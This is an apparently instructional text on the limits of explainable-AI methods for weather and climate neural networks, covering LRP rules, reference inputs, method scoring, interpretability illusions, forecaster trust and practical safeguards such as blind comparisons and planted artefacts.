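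The result for positive-only LRP matters more here, because Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn used that rule for GREMLIN. In one of the temperature examples, the Atlantic lowered the true value, but the rule gave it positive scores. A small network shows how this can happen. Let $x_1$ be rotation and $x_2$ the echo next to the storm, and let

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_2),\qquad y=h_1-3h_2 .$$

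For $x_1=6$ and $x_2=1$, the output is $7-3=4$. Without the neighbouring echo it would be 6, so the echo lowered the output by 2. The basic LRP rule correctly gives 6 to rotation and −2 to the echo. The positive-only rule leaves out the path through $h_2$ because its weight is negative. It assigns the whole output of 4 to $h_1$ and splits it in the ratio 6 to 1, so the echo gets a score of +0.57.

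GREMLIN's LRP maps could therefore have marked cloud edges that lowered the estimated echo. The artificial storms, in which sharper edges raised the estimate, are better evidence than the maps of whether edges raise or lower it.

The benchmarks have limits too. In the temperature problem, no input changes another input's effect. But when two inputs can substitute for each other, as rotation and the hook echo did in the earlier example, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. The known answer also describes the data rather than the network. Neighbouring grid points have similar temperatures, so a network could predict $y$ very well while relying on a neighbouring point. An explanation map that correctly showed this would score lower on the benchmark.

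*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) raises the same problem for photographs in its evaluation of class-activation maps, the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM. A network may recognize a bird partly by its background, so the bird's outline does not reliably show what a map should highlight. The paper instead places circles, squares and triangles, some very small, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, and considers it reasonable to assume that the network's decision then depends on the shapes.

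### The choice of reference input

A contribution is always relative to something. For a linear network $y=\sum_i w_ix_i$, the contribution of input $i$ is

$$w_i\,(x_i-\hat x_i),$$

where $\hat x$ is a reference input that the analyst or the method has chosen. Take the earlier network $y=5x_1+x_2$ and a storm with no lightning and a cloud coldness of 3. With a reference of zero, lightning contributes nothing and the cloud contributes 3. If the reference is an average storm with lightning 0.2 and coldness 2, the missing lightning contributes −1 and the cloud contributes +1. The first map would lead an analyst to think lightning played no part in the forecast, and the second that its absence mattered as much as the cloud.

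Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, showed how much the choice of baseline matters when explaining a climate network's estimates. They used 80 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100 from one climate model. The network receives one year's temperature map from a single simulation and estimates the global mean temperature averaged over all 80, which removes most of the natural variability. For the year 2022 in one simulation, it estimated 15.4 °C, which was almost exactly right. They explained this one estimate against four baselines.

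| Reference map | Network's output for it | Difference to explain | Where the main contributions lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C | Mostly between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

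The Himalayas are unimportant in the first row but among the most important regions in the second. The first map explains why the Earth is not at freezing point, and the second explains why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century. The first map uses zero as its reference, which is very common, but it would mislead an analyst looking for the fingerprint of global warming.

The claim is only that the reference can change the map, and one forecast is enough to show that. The study cannot show how large the change usually is.

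Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values layer by layer, gave almost identical maps when they used the same reference. Some apparent disagreements between methods may therefore come from unstated differences in reference. LRP uses a reference of zero unless modified, and most of its rules give a score of zero to any input value of exactly zero.

The maps produced by some explanation methods depend on the units of the input. In the experiment with frames, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* reports what happened when 1 was subtracted from every pixel, which set the frame pixels to 0, and the network was adjusted to keep every prediction the same. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with a blank reference and most LRP rules stopped highlighting the frames and mostly marked their outlines. Switching a temperature input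 from kelvin to degrees Celsius is the same kind of change.

### Scoring methods without a known answer

In *Finding the right XAI method*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) doubt that there is a true explanation to compare the methods against, and score them on properties that a good explanation should have. Their networks, one dense and one convolutional, identify which decade a yearly temperature map from climate simulations belongs to. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than a map of random numbers. The table gives results for the dense network.

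| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Slight noise in the input should barely change the map | 0.85 to 0.93 for every method |
| Faithfulness | Replacing the highest-scored pixels should change the prediction | Up to 0.6 for gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and basic LRP; lower for saliency |
| Randomization | Randomizing the weights should change the map | 0.58 to 0.99, with saliency and its variants ahead |
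| Complexity | The scores should be concentrated in a few places | At most 0.47 |
| Localization | The highest scores should fall in a region that experts expect to matter | Low for every method |

No method is best in every respect. In the experiment on frames, combining the two LRP rules gave the most accurate maps. For the convolutional climate network, however, Bommer and colleagues found the combined version less faithful than most other methods that measure contributions. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so their results do not contradict each other, but neither study supports a general recommendation.

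Bommer and colleagues also found that methods can disagree on the direction of an effect. For the year 2068, Deep SHAP and basic LRP gave opposite signs to parts of the map, including parts of a cool patch in the North Atlantic that earlier work had identified as important. Whether such an area appears to support the predicted decade or count against it therefore depends on which of the two methods the analyst uses. Both methods used zero as the reference here, so the reference does not explain the disagreement. Bommer and colleagues attribute it to the different principles behind the methods.

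The localization test scores a map by how well it agrees with the region experts expected the network to use. The experts chose the North Atlantic, and they acknowledge that the low scores may mean they chose badly. If the network had learned to use a different region, the most accurate map would have scored worst.

### Good forecasts with the wrong sensitivities

An explanation can describe the network correctly and still be wrong about the weather. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, separated the two by using a system with known equations. The Lorenz-63 system is a set of three equations that Edward Lorenz derived from a model of convection in 1963, and it is the standard small example of chaos:

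$$\frac{dx}{dt}=10(y-x),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=x(28-z)-y,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z .$$

Their network forecasts $x$, $y$ and $z$ 0.25 time units ahead from their current values, and explains 99.99% of the variance. They used the equations to calculate the true sensitivity of each forecast value to each starting value, and made separate physical references for methods that measure contributions.

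The network's sensitivities and contributions can depart most from the physical ones where its forecasts are best. A simple function shows why accuracy gives so little protection. If the truth is $g(x)$ and a network has learned

$$f(x)=g(x)+0.01\sin(100x),$$

its error is never more than 0.01, but its slope can be wrong by as much as 1. Training on forecast errors penalizes the first kind of mistake and hardly notices the second.

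A saliency map of $f$ would accurately describe the network, including its wrong slope, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the atmosphere responds in the same way. Analysts are most inclined to make this mistake with a network's best forecasts, because accurate forecasts make the explanation seem correct. A three-variable system is much simpler than a radar image, though, and Higgs and colleagues point out that larger systems add strongly correlated inputs and usually have no physical reference to check against.

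### When the strongest examples mislead

Language model researchers often try to work out what a neuron detects by reading the texts that give it the highest values. This is the same procedure as reading the best hits. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues applied it to BERT, a language model from Google, using several collections of text. A neuron's top sentences often shared a clear theme within one collection but had a different, equally clear theme in another. The researchers concluded that the neuron encoded something more complex than either theme, and that each collection covered only a narrow part of the language.

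Suppose a neuron in a storm forecasting network adds up rotation and rain, and an archive of supercells has rotation from 0 to 10 and rain from 0 to 2. The 100 highest values will nearly all come from strongly rotating storms, and an analyst will call it a rotation neuron. Another analyst, using an archive of tropical rain with the ranges reversed, will call it a rain neuron. A third archive with more of the same supercells would make the first analyst more confident in the wrong label.

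The tornado network's best hits looked alike in two archives with quite different mixes of weather, which is somewhat reassuring, but its best correct nulls differed between the archives.

Later work on language models changed the procedure in two ways. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had one model write a description of a neuron from example texts, then use only that description to predict the neuron's values on other texts. They scored the description by how well the predictions matched the real values. Paulo and colleagues (2024) found that descriptions based on examples from the whole range of values covered more of the cases in which a feature was active, but sometimes covered the very strongest cases less well.

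A weather service could borrow both ideas. After studying the best hits, an analyst might write that the network gives higher probabilities to storms with strong rotation and no close neighbours. Another meteorologist would then use this sentence to predict which storm got the higher probability in each of 100 pairs, drawn at random from the full range of forecasts. Guessing gives 50 right answers on average, and about 95% of guessers score between 40 and 60. A score of 85 would suggest that the sentence describes much of the network's behaviour, while a score of 58, which is within the range of guessing, would suggest that it describes little beyond the best hits.

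### What readers notice

An explanation map is useful only if a person sees what is wrong with it. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the source tag in the horse pictures because it is a line of text in one place, and anyone can see that it is not part of the horse.

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested harder cases in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted artefacts in training images so that the classifiers demonstrably relied on them, then asked whether explanations would reveal an artefact to someone who did not know what to look for. They tested explanation maps, concept-based explanations, and rankings of the most influential training examples. None was effective when the artefact was unknown, and the methods did especially badly with hard-to-see artefacts, such as a blurred background. Explanation maps could also make a network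 appear to depend on an artefact when it did not.

A relevance map marks locations, so it cannot show that a network relied on blur, which has no specific location. Weather data have many similar properties that a network could use. For example, if a radar archive changed its smoothing in a year with many tornadoes, a network could learn to associate the smoother texture with tornadoes. The map would probably show relevance all over the storm, which would look reasonable.

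Forecasters, who would have to act on the output, use example cases in their own way. For *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 forecasters from different US National Weather Service offices for about 90 minutes each. Nine assessed a neural network that predicts whether a storm will be a supercell, part of a line or disorganized, and the other seven assessed a random forest that predicts large hail.

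In a survey before the interview, most of the forecasters said it was essential to examine a product's predictions for past cases when learning to use the product. At least half also wanted to know how it fails, both while learning the product and on shift. Neither a ranking of inputs nor an explanation map was among the 13 attributes that at least half considered essential in either setting.

A couple of good examples did not convince the forecasters. One said that "it's got to be multiple cases", and that they had to be cases the forecaster had personally worked through. Another described building a mental catalogue of which model does well in which weather pattern. The forecasters' first trust ratings ranged from 2 to 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and three declined to give one. After they read about the product's training, inputs and accuracy, the ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9. One forecaster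 whose rating rose from 2 to 8 still would not completely trust the product without more personal experience.

The interviews show what forecasters say they want, but 16 people are too few to estimate how common each view is. The interviews do not show whether looking at past cases makes forecasters better at telling good guidance from bad. The cases that forecasters happen to remember are neither chosen at random nor ranked, and one memorable failure may influence a forecaster's judgment more than 50 routine successes do.

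### How a plausible map comes to look like proof

The forecasters who gave a product a moderate or high rating at first sight often said its output matched their own understanding of storms. This is a sensible first check, and researchers also apply it to explanation maps, but it is unclear how much a match should count.

Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the network uses the physical cue, and $M$ the observation that the map looks plausible. Bayes' rule gives

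$$\frac{P(H\mid M)}{P(\text{not }H\mid M)}=\frac{P(M\mid H)}{P(M\mid \text{not }H)}\cdot\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} .$$

Suppose the analyst initially gives a 50% probability that the network uses the cue, and that a network using it would produce a plausible map 90% of the time. If a network using something else would produce one only 10% of the time, seeing a plausible map raises the analyst's probability to 90%. If it would produce one 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 60%. For storms, the rate for networks using something else may be closer to 60% than to 10%, because an untrained filter could reproduce much of the tornado network's saliency map.

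Experts also find explanations easily, which makes more maps look plausible. In the climate example, the high latitudes contributed little to the difference between 2022 and the nineteenth century, although they had warmed a great deal. Mamalakis and colleagues hypothesize that temperatures there vary too much from year to year to be a reliable guide, and they may well be right. But if the map had highlighted the Arctic, the strong warming there would have been an equally good explanation. Because experts could have explained either result, the map is weak evidence that the network bases its predictions on the reasons a climate scientist would give.

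Trying several methods makes this worse. If a meaningless map has a 30% chance of looking plausible, an analyst who tries eight unrelated methods or settings has a $1-0.7^8$, or 94%, chance of finding at least one that looks plausible. Real methods overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but an analyst who publishes only the best-looking map still discards most of the evidence. Mamalakis and colleagues warn of this cherry-picking. They add that a map highlighting a cat's ears makes sense to people but does not prove that the network used the ears.

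### Working safeguards

Most of these problems have practical remedies. The easiest is for the analyst to record, before looking at any maps, how many cases to inspect and by what rule, which explanation method and reference input to use, and what result would count against the expected interpretation. To choose the method, the analyst can follow Bommer and colleagues, who first decide which properties matter for the task, then score the available methods on those properties and choose one. For their dense network they chose basic LRP, and they recommend adding a saliency-type method because it may show other aspects of the decision.

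Extreme cases should be compared with random ones. An analyst studying the 100 worst misses could mix them with 100 random storms and remove the labels, so that the person describing the maps does not know which are which. If the description "relevance next to the storm" turns up in 70 of the misses and 65 of the random storms, it reflects a general pattern in the network or the method and does not explain the misses. Adding maps from a network with random weights would show whether that person can tell a real map from a meaningless one.

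An analyst then needs to test the hypothesis on data other than the cases that suggested it. As with the scores by hour, an analyst who looks for many patterns in one set of cases will probably find one that is there by chance and is unlikely to appear again in another year of storms. Lagerquist and colleagues tested both versions of the tornado network on storms from 2011, so a pattern found in those storms needs to be tested on another year. If the analyst changes the hypothesis after seeing the result, the revised hypothesis needs new data again.

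The test should examine the network's forecasts, not just more maps. For example, the analyst can erase the echo next to the missed storms, having stated beforehand how large a rise in probability would confirm the hypothesis. Luck and label errors will still affect which storms are in the new sets of misses and false alarms, but not how the network's output responds to the erasure.

A team can also test its whole procedure by planting artefacts, as Adebayo and colleagues did. One member adds a faint mark or a slight blur to most of the tornadic images in a copy of the training data and trains a second network on it. A colleague who doesn't know what was changed then inspects both networks in the usual way. If the colleague finds the planted cue, the team has some reason to trust the inspection when it finds no cue of that kind in the real network. If the colleague misses it, finding no such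 cue in the real network is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use one, and the team would need more cases, another method or a direct test of the input.
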